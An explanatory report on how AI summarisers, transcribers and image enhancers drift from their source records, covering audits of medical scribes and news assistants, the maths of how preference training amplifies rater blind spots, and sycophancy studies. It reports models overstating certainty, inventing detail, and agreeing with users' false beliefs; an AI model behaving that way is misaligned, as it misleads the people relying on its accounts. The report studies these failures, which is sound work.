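# AI systems that make records more appealing and less faithful

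## What does it mean for a summary, transcript or enhanced image to be faithful?

People use *records*, such as documents, recordings, photographs and videos, to find out what someone said or what happened. Increasingly, though, they work from a version that an AI system has made from the record, such as a summary of a meeting, a transcript of a medical consultation or a sharpened frame from a security camera. A system that supplies such versions is an *intermediary*.

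Intermediaries do three main kinds of work. Summarising shortens a text and keeps what matters in it. Transcription turns speech into writing. Enhancement makes an image, video or sound clearer, sometimes by adding detail that no camera or microphone captured. All three necessarily alter the record, which becomes a problem when the changes make the result more pleasant to use but less true to the original. What makes these systems' output less faithful, and what can we learn about preventing it from older institutions such as courts, news organisations and the bodies that set standards for tracing where a file came from?

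### One sentence from a patient

Suppose a patient tells a doctor: "I, I stopped the tablets, well, most days, since March."

A *verbatim transcript* keeps all of that, including the repeated "I" and the "well". A *clean transcript* removes fillers, repeats and false starts for easier reading: "I stopped the tablets most days since March." For the medical file, a one-line summary may be enough, and "Patient reports missing the tablets on most days since March" is faithful. "Patient stopped the medication in March" is shorter and firmer, and looks like something a busy doctor would write, but it leaves out that the patient apparently still takes the tablets on some days. A doctor who relies on it may read the next blood test as if the drug had not affected the result.

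*Fidelity*, or faithfulness, is how well the processed version preserves what the record contains, whether or not the record is true. *Factual accuracy* is agreement with the world. Suppose a record says that a patient has been missing doses since March, but the pharmacy's files show that the patient missed most doses from January onwards. A summary that repeats "since March" is faithful but inaccurate, while one that silently substitutes "since January" is accurate but unfaithful.

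A US defamation case depended on this distinction. In 2007 the television network ABC broadcast a clip of the preacher Frederick Price listing a 25-room mansion, a yacht and a private jet. Price had said this in a sermon while speaking as an imaginary man who was wealthy and spiritually unfulfilled. A trial court dismissed the suit because Price really was rich. In *Price v. Stossel* (Schroeder, 2010), a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal, holding that the clip should be compared with what Price had said in the sermon, not with his actual wealth.

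That reasoning comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), in which a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that appeared nowhere in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. The justices accepted that writers tidy up speech. They asked whether an alteration materially changes the meaning, and noted that even an exact quotation can distort when taken out of context. The ruling governs libel suits by public figures, so it is narrower than a definition of fidelity, but the same test works for the tablets example. A doctor wouldn't care if a summary dropped the second "I", but would need "most days" because leaving it out changes the answer.

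*Appeal* covers the qualities that make people prefer one version to another, such as fluency, confidence, sharpness, brevity or agreeable content. It isn't bad in itself, and appealing versions are often faithful. The clean transcript above is easier to read than the verbatim one and loses little for most purposes. The transcription company Rev reported in *Reverb* (2024) that caption readers preferred a style halfway between verbatim and clean, which keeps the content and drops some of the stutters. A muddled summary can mislead as badly as a slick one. The cases that need explaining are those where people prefer the less faithful version.

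### Five ways to depart from a record

Small edits to the faithful summary show the main types of departure.

| Line in the file | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Patient reports missing the tablets on most days since March because of nausea. | Added content: the patient gave no reason. |
| Patient stopped the medication in March. | Changed content: a partial stop has become a complete one. |
| Patient reports missing tablets. | Omission: how often, and since when. |
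| Patient confirms missing the tablets on most days since March. | Changed certainty: a hesitant estimate has become a confirmation. |
| Patient admits neglecting the tablets on most days since March. | Changed tone: a report has become a confession. |

The types overlap. "Patient stopped the medication in March" changes the content by omitting the words "most days", which qualified everything around them.

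A *hallucination* is content in the output that the record does not support, whether added or changed. Paraphrase and fair inference do not count. The usage goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which separated hallucinations that garble material from the source from those that bring in material from outside it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both kinds with an article reporting that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying they rejected it contradicts the article, while one that mentions Chinese trials of a Covid vaccine adds a claim the article neither supports nor contradicts.

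An addition to a summary can be true and still be unfaithful to the source. One system that Maynez and colleagues examined added the year 2016 to a summary of an article about a London mayoral election. The year was correct, but the article never gave it. They were willing to accept such additions when they improve the summary, which seems sensible for a sports report. It is a poor rule for records, because someone who reads a summary to learn what a witness said needs to know that the witness said it, and a correct guess doesn't provide that assurance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for departures from the material the model received.

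Real errors look much like the invented ones. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, products that draft a doctor's note from a consultation, using notes generated in June and August 2026. They found errors that would not strike a reader as badly written. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose. Another note recorded an ECG as done when the patient still had to arrange it. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one product inserted "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

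A rewritten sentence can keep every fact and still mislead by changing how certain the claim sounds. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, give the example of "possible pneumonia" rewritten as "pneumonia", where the first may call for another scan and the second for immediate treatment. They tested three models from 2025 (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), which kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time unless the prompt asked for it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, treat expressed certainty separately from truth. On average, each of their five models (gpt-5.4-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a Gemini 3.1 model, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) changed the source's certainty in between 30% and 49% of its rewrites, and most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba have all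 released newer models since. The measurement is also imprecise, because human annotators in the second study agreed only weakly about which of two texts was more certain.

People do this too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which writers in the media made about 30% of scientific findings sound stronger. Even so, the hedge in the tablets sentence looks easy to lose in automatic processing. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that compressing transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges like "well, most days", while formal hedges survived more often.

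Faithfulness in tone is harder to assess. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), when language models revised essays about self-driving cars, positive wording rose by 37–54% and negative wording by 24–38%, whereas human revisers barely changed either. An earlier study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), tested models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Phi-3-mini. Their summaries of product reviews tended to play down praise. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the material, and in either case a reader who saw only the output could not detect it.

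The same definitions apply to images. Suppose the patient also shows the doctor a blurred photograph of the packet, on which the strength might be 20 mg or 30 mg. Software that renders a crisp "20 mg" has added content, even if 20 is correct. *Hallucination Score* (2025) offers a partial test: detail is hallucinated if degrading the enhanced picture again could not plausibly reproduce the poor original. Failing the test is strong evidence of hallucination, but an image with the wrong number can still pass, since a 2 and a 3 can shrink to the same smudge. *HalluGen* (2025), on image restoration, describes the typical error as "plausible but incorrect structures". Some errors are much larger. *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution* (2025) includes an output in which a man has become a parakeet, and reports that models with high visual quality can still drastically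 change what an image contains.

### Every summary leaves something out

A faithful version of a record can leave some of it out; otherwise only a full copy would count as faithful. The computer scientist Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of the source, by selection or generalisation, to what is important in it. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, use the theory of data compression to show that, for any level of distortion a reader will tolerate, no method can produce summaries shorter on average than a certain length.

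Faithfulness is therefore best judged by what the reader needs. Sparck Jones argued that purpose (who will read a summary, in what situation, for what use) matters more than any other factor in summarising, and that a general-purpose summary does not exist. "Question about tablets" is a good summary of the patient's sentence for a receptionist booking an appointment, but it is useless to the prescriber. A neurologist might want the stumble on "I, I", which both the clean transcript and the summary leave out. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) point out in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* that patterns of hesitation and repetition can help to diagnose neurological and speech disorders.

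*Omission* means leaving out content that matters to the reader's purpose. Leaving out anything else is just summarising. This definition depends on a judgement about what matters, which is unstable without written criteria. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, accept that a concise note can rightly drop facts from the consultation. But when they had two leading AI models grade how much the same details mattered, agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, a different pair of models grading a different set of details reached 0.66, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement.

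A measure of faithfulness has to count omissions as well as unsupported content, because otherwise a system can score well by producing nothing. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that, under prompts that warned against making things up, ChatGPT-5-mini (OpenAI has since released newer models) scored close to perfect on faithfulness in the same conditions where it was refusing to answer.

### How a language model writes, and what preference training adds

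Most AI summaries come from large language models. These models take in text and calculate what is most likely to come next, according to CSET's explainer *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software then picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model learns to do this in *pre-training*, by predicting the next word across enormous quantities of writing.

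When the input includes a transcript, its words shift the model's probabilities for the next word, which is why summaries are usually about the right subject. Pre-training also affects these probabilities. For example, it makes "stopped the medication in March" more likely than "stopped most days", because the first is a more ordinary phrase in medical notes. Nothing in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the record, though a developer can add a separate check. Maynez and colleagues made a related point about the summarisers of 2020, which were trained to match the wording of reference summaries. Such training does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

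A model that has only been pre-trained is also awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models, both now old, continue the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, followed by a rambling string of dates and stray facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, gave the name and the years in office and stopped. This further training, called *post-training*, includes teaching the model to follow instructions and, for tasks such as mathematics, rewarding answers that a program can check.

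It also includes *preference training*, which teaches a model to produce the outputs that people choose over the alternatives. Usually, people see two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one, though sometimes another model picks instead. Developers train a *reward model* on these choices so that it can score answers nobody has compared. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. According to Lambert, this stage is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and the score is at best a proxy for what developers want.

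This stage provides much of what makes these systems usable, and people's choices can also reward fidelity when they can see the record and take the time to check it. Given only the two summaries of the patient's sentence, a person might well choose "Patient stopped the medication in March" because it is crisper. To choose the other one for the right reason, that person would have to hear the recording and notice "most days".

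## How often do AI summaries depart from their sources, and do readers act on the difference?

To learn how often real AI systems drop a qualifier such as "most days", researchers have to check many summaries against their sources. The best-known figure comes from a study that did something slightly different.

### The 45% figure

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In the test, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity in May and June 2025. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

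Each broadcaster asked every assistant the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and requested that it use the broadcaster's own stories where possible. The journalists judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, though some percentages are based on fewer answers.

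| Significant problem | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | All answers |
| Sourcing | 31% | All answers |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | All answers |
| Missing context | 14% | All answers |
| Inaccurate use of the broadcaster's own reporting | 15% | Answers that cited the broadcaster |
| Inaccurate quotations | 12% | Answers containing a direct quotation |
| Opinions or slant wrongly credited to the broadcaster | 6% | Answers that cited the broadcaster |

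The assistants had to search for material, choose some of it and write an answer, rather than summarize an article they were given. They could make mistakes at any of these steps, so the 45% of answers with a significant problem isn't a rate of unfaithful summaries. The sourcing figure also includes answers that gave no link. Gemini raised that figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% or fewer for each of the other assistants. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant problem falls from 45% to about a third.

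Some of the errors were faithful to their sources. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. That accurately reflected the 2023 CBC story it cited, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), but Sweden had joined in 2024. The toolkit's separate category for "lack of fidelity to sources" includes Gemini's claim that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page that Gemini cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

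The study's closest figure to a fidelity rate is therefore the 15% of answers that cited a broadcaster and got its reporting significantly wrong. The figure for quotations is useful too, because a quotation should reproduce the exact words. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation", but in the BBC story she had spoken of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation".

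These errors did not always make the answers more appealing. The new quotation is smoother than the old one but duller. ChatGPT also made a finding far less striking when it told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had counted 219 disasters, examined 29 of them in detail and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

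The assistants tended to sound sure of their answers. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and several broadcasters complained that a polished, confident tone hid weak evidence. That confidence may have made the answers more appealing, but nobody asked readers which answers they liked. The study therefore shows that the assistants made errors, but not whether efforts to make the answers appealing caused them.

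The judging also has limits. The journalists who marked the answers worked for the organisations whose reporting was at stake. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU thinks part of that range is probably due to some journalists marking more strictly than others.

The assistants seem to have improved over the months before the study. In an earlier BBC test, 51% of answers from December 2024 had a significant problem, compared with 37% of the BBC's own answers in the second round. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no third round seems to have followed. When the EBU called for stricter accountability for AI companies in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still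 relied on the October 2025 figures.

### Answering from the wrong article

A newer test helps separate misreading a source from failing to find it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The questions were about details such as figures, places and named sources, and covered six regional services in six languages. The chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Grok 4. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

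The best chatbots chose the right answer from a list more than 90% of the time. When the chatbots had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points across the group.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article by two of the researchers, breaks down the 1,497 wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions. In 39% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it answered from a different source on the same topic. For example, one chatbot was asked for India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi story put it at 7%, but the chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. Chatbots that found the right article almost always answered correctly.

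This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who gives a model a document directly. But picking one detail out of an article, when the correct answer is among the options, is much easier than deciding what belongs in a summary and how firmly to state it. We also can't tell from the audit how many of the EBU's errors had the same cause, though it suggests that a model may get the news wrong because it used the wrong page, even if it read that page accurately.

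In one part of the audit, the researchers slipped a small falsehood into some of the questions, such as a wrong attribution or an invented detail. Four leading models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most easily misled model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. Going along with a mistaken premise is agreeable, but a tendency to please users doesn't fully explain the errors, because the model that challenged users most often didn't give the most correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the falsehoods but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. The most correct answers came from Grok 4, which noticed only 59% of the falsehoods but often found the real facts through its searches anyway.

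### Where people still write better summaries

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries that people and models wrote from the same documents. It scores fidelity and appeal separately, which makes it easier to compare the two directly. The study used five models that were current in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Most of their makers have released newer models since.

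The material consisted of Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten as science news, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, three people saw the source and six summaries, one by a human and five by the models, without knowing who or what had written each summary. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (how much of the important content it covers), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six.

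On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than AI summaries on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. These gaps are modest and don't show how many summaries contained an error, but they do show that the summary that reads best can be less faithful to the source.

A single preference score doesn't show how summaries differ on each quality, because each judge combines several qualities using their own private weights. Suppose a human summary is 0.4 points better on faithfulness, a model's is 0.2 points better on coherence, and they are otherwise equal. These gaps are roughly the size of those Liu and colleagues measured. A judge who weights both qualities equally will choose the human summary, but one who gives coherence more than twice as much weight as faithfulness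 will choose the model's. The recorded vote is only "human" or "model", so it doesn't show which quality decided the choice.

Readers without the source may choose the more coherent summary even if they care much more about fidelity. Liu and colleagues think that overall preference votes help to explain why some earlier studies found model summaries as good as human ones, or better. Their own judges had the source, and overall they ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66–90% of comparisons. This suggests that people do not always prefer the smoother version, at least when they can check it against the source and are paid to do so.

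Changing the models' instructions narrowed the human lead on faithfulness only slightly, whether the models were asked to list the main claims before writing or to check a draft against the source and correct it. When the researchers paid people to write 120 new summaries without AI help, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five kinds of material, so the lead did not arise because the models had met weak or familiar examples.

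The human summaries scored higher than the models' on four of the five kinds of material, with science news the exception. When the researchers used automatic tools to check each claim in the science news against the source paper alone, the tools found support for about 69% of the claims in the human articles and 72–75% of those in the models' versions. Liu and colleagues explain that science writers add background that is true but absent from the paper. The human articles' scores recovered once the tools could also consult the web.

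That supports the writers' factual accuracy more than their faithfulness to the source. The judges had rated the human-written articles higher for faithfulness, so they may have accepted true additions that would count as unfaithful in a strict comparison with the source.

This study comes closest to showing the trade-off, because the same models that led on fluency trailed on faithfulness. But it does not show that writing fluently made them less faithful. A model could be fluent because it was trained on a vast amount of good prose, and unfaithful because it handles long documents badly. There are signs that document length matters. When the researchers had the models judge the science news, the human lead on faithfulness was more than twice as large for the longest third of the papers as for the shortest third.

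### Errors that lean one way

Random errors should go in both directions. If most go in the same direction, they have a systematic cause, although it may not be an effort to make the summaries more appealing.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to check for conclusions broader than the research supported. For example, changing "the drug was effective in these patients" to "the drug is effective" extends the result to people who weren't studied.

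Most of the models generalised beyond their sources even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in science summaries written by people. The newest models tested, which included ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 and have since been succeeded. Newer models in the test tended to do worse than older ones, so there is little reason to assume that later models are free of the problem.

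In the science news that Liu and colleagues studied, the models kept closer to the paper than the human writers did. This doesn't contradict the finding above, because the two studies counted different departures. A human writer may add an explanation of what a protein does without exaggerating the paper's result. A model that adds nothing can still exaggerate the result by leaving out the words "in mice".

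The broad version of a claim is shorter, firmer and easier to remember, so selecting for appeal could produce this bias. Training on headlines and textbooks, where general statements are common, could also produce it. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison shows the bias but cannot separate these causes.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models' summaries of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. It is an earlier version of the paper described above on playing down praise. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3-mini, all long superseded. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from its source's in about 22% of cases.

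Few of these changes were complete reversals. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6–7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. Shifts from neutral to positive made up less than 3%. In the interviews, some negative passages became neutral and slightly fewer neutral ones became negative, so the changes partly cancelled out. In about 6% of cases, the summaries also followed the opening of the source noticeably more closely than its middle, which matters when a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint.

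The models turned enthusiastic reviews into dull ones more often than the reverse, so none of this looks like a push towards content that pleases shoppers or sellers. Part of the 22% may also be noise, because a model assigned the labels and a very small change in wording can move a borderline review between positive and neutral.

### What a summary does to a decision

An unfaithful summary does less harm if readers check it. In the EBU study, journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, and few people will spend that long. BBC survey research published alongside it found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

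There is some evidence that summaries change what people do. In the later version of Alessa and colleagues' paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, people were 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The effect is large, but its cause is uncertain. The summaries in the larger sample removed praise more often than they added it, so these summaries cannot usually be more positive than the reviews. A shorter and clearer text might make a purchase feel safer without misstating anything.

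*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) describes an experiment on what happens when readers see both a summary and its source. The researchers took the AI-written overviews that Amazon displays above customer reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rewrote some overviews to reverse the verdict while keeping the structure the same. In the camera overview, they changed customers' praise for the picture quality to concerns about it and described the autofocus as slow instead of fast.

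The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They first saw the seller's description, then either the overview or a set of customer reviews, and finally the other. After each step they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it, so the researchers could see how each piece of information changed their answers.

The overviews shifted people's opinions toward their verdict, and negative overviews did so more than positive ones, so a summary doesn't have to be pleasant to be persuasive. When the overview and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Readers who reach the source can therefore recover from a misleading summary.

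The order of the overview and the reviews mattered most. An overview had more influence if it came before the reviews than after them, whereas the reviews had a similar effect either way. Amazon, like many search engines, puts the summary first. Everyone in the experiment read the reviews because the survey showed them, but on a real page people can stop at the summary. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it.

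The researchers wrote the misleading overviews themselves, so the experiment measures their influence on readers, not how often Amazon's summaries are unfaithful. The results also give a reason to doubt readers' own reports of how much they rely on a summary, because participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful even though the AI overview sometimes changed their minds more.

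## Why do training and product testing favour the version people like?

Developers train models on people's opinions of summaries, and companies use such opinions to decide which features to keep. In both cases, the opinion may come from someone who has seen only the summary, not the record it summarizes.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Preference training usually starts with a request and two outputs. Suppose the request is to summarise the consultation in which the patient talked about not taking the tablets. Summary A reads "Patient reports missing the tablets on most days since March." Summary B reads "Since March, the patient has missed the tablets on most days because of nausea." B is more polished and seems more complete, but the patient never mentioned nausea.

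A rater picks one of the two. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and fits a reward model to them, usually with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two summaries, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores predict an even split, and the further B's score rises above A's, the more often B should win. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If B wins a share p of its comparisons with A, the gap that fits best is:

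r(B) − r(A) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters notice the made-up nausea 20% of the time, and then always choose A. The other 80% of the time, they choose B in seven cases out of ten because it reads better. B therefore wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the comparisons, and its score is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, higher than A's. The reward model receives only the votes, so it cannot distinguish raters who rejected a false statement from those who just preferred A's style.

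### How a narrow majority becomes a habit

A language model trained to chase this score without limit tends to produce strange text, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard version, in which training tries to maximise:

average reward − λ × KL(trained model, starting model)

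KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The penalty weight λ sets the price of moving. This trade-off has an exact solution. For any possible summary y,

P(y) after training = P(y) before training × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for A removes Z:

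odds of B over A after training = odds before training × e^((r(B) − r(A))/λ)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is e^2.4, or about 11. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model would write B 92% of the time, even though raters preferred B by only 56 to 44.

The results in the table depend heavily on the share of errors that raters catch. The last column covers only the two summaries and is calculated as if the starting model was equally likely to write either.

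| Raters catch the error | B wins | Reward gap | B's odds over A | B's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 63% | 0.53 | multiplied by 205 | 99.5% |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 | multiplied by 11 | 92% |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | unchanged | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | divided by 25 | 4% |

Raters only have to catch the error about 29% of the time for B to lose its advantage. Above that rate, training pushes the model strongly towards A. A heavier penalty, with a weight of 0.5, would multiply B's odds by only 1.6 at a catch rate of 20%, but it would also weaken the useful effects of training.

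The starting model also matters. If it wrote B only once for every 99 times it wrote A, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise B's share to about 10%, not 92%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes an unwanted behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's outputs with that behaviour have a higher average e^(r/λ) than those without it. The change is small when the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. This kind of training amplifies a bias already in the reward.

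Some systems use the reward model more simply. They generate several drafts and show the user the one with the highest score, so B needs to score only slightly higher than A to be chosen. With four drafts, each equally likely to be A or B, the user sees B unless all four are A, so B appears 94% of the time.

Developers train on many pairs, and real training only approximates the exact solution. A reward model also has to learn general features from the choices in its training data so that it can score new summaries. If people usually choose the polished summary, and are usually right to, the model will probably learn to reward polish. A polished summary with an invented reason will then score higher because people chose other polished summaries that were accurate.

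### What raters miss

The 20% catch rate is made up, but *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed that raters' success at spotting errors depends partly on how confident the text sounds. The models used are long out of date: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct, two of Cohere's Command models and, in one experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat. The results are still of historical interest because they concern the people doing the rating.

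Crowdworkers checked 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. Different crowdworkers rated the same texts overall from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They then checked a sample of the outputs themselves and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed errors of both kinds, and missed more when the wording was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

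In the worked example, if a confident tone lowered the catch rate from 30% to 20%, B would go from losing narrowly to winning clearly. The researchers' own marks are an imperfect standard, though, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also found that more assertive texts got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but acknowledged that good texts may tend to be more assertive.

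In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied why people preferred some summaries to others. They took 5,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from a set of human comparisons released by OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to identify features of each summary and a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate which features were associated with being preferred.

Summaries with many invented facts did worst of all, so raters did care about hallucination. But having no invented facts ranked only seventh among the features that helped a summary win, behind clarity, fluency and a style that matched the original post. A single invented fact, as in the worked example, made little difference either way. GPT-4 was only 89% accurate at detecting invented facts, and its mistakes may have hidden some of the effect.

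In the same data, fluent and clear summaries tended to contain fewer invented facts. Rewarding fluency could therefore make summaries more faithful on average, though the occasional fluent summary could still contain errors.

### When the more consistent summary loses

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (May 2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained summarisers to be consistent with the source and then asked a judge which summaries were better overall. They used BART-large, GPT-J, Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. All four are small or old, and newer models have since replaced them.

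Each model wrote two very similar summaries of a document. Two automatic measures scored how consistent each summary was with the source, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the measures agreed. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which directly makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model.

For Reddit posts, the researchers could compare three of the resulting models with versions trained on people's overall preferences. The middle columns of the table give scores out of 100 on AlignScore, another automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary. The last column shows how often ChatGPT-4o-mini, which has also been superseded, preferred the consistency-trained version to the preference-trained one.

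| Model | Starting model | Trained on people's preferences | Trained for consistency | Consistency version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2% |

Training on people's preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. On FactCC, another automatic measure, it lowered the scores of BART and Llama but raised GPT-J's. Training for consistency raised both scores for every model, but the judge usually preferred the other version.

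Ye and colleagues asked the judge to explain its choices. The summaries it chose had more detail, while the consistency-trained ones were more abstract and left out details that might have introduced an error. The researchers also suggest that ChatGPT makes choices like those of human raters because its developers trained it on similar preferences. This matters because developers often use models instead of people as judges.

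The judge's preference may have been partly justified. AlignScore measures whether the source supports what a summary contains, so a model can improve its score by including less. A reader who needs the missing details would be right to choose the longer version. The test shows that an overall vote and a consistency score can favour different summaries, but it doesn't show how many of the judge's choices were mistakes.

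Preference training does not make every kind of summary less faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), the models' preference for faithful summaries fell sharply during this training only on safety-related material.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

Raters may prefer an output that agrees with their opinions. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement *sycophancy*. Suppose the doctor asks for a summary of the consultation and adds, "I think this patient has come off the drug." The summary would agree with the doctor if it read "Patient stopped the medication in March", and correct the doctor if it read "missing the tablets on most days".

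*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes several forms of sycophancy, including leaving out a relevant caveat because it would be uncomfortable to raise, and expressing as much certainty as the user does rather than as much as the evidence supports. Either could distort a summary without adding any invented facts.

Some reward models favour agreement with the user. In March 2026, *One Bias After Another* tested five public reward models (a DeBERTa model, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI) on four sets of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise got right, the model switched to the user's answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the range was 22% to 55%. Shapira and colleagues also found that rewards often favoured agreement with a user's false belief, and that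 training on such rewards changed models' behaviour in every setting they tried.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' political answers shifted when users disclosed their opinion, and also when they disclosed only their identity. Disclosing both shifted the answers by less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

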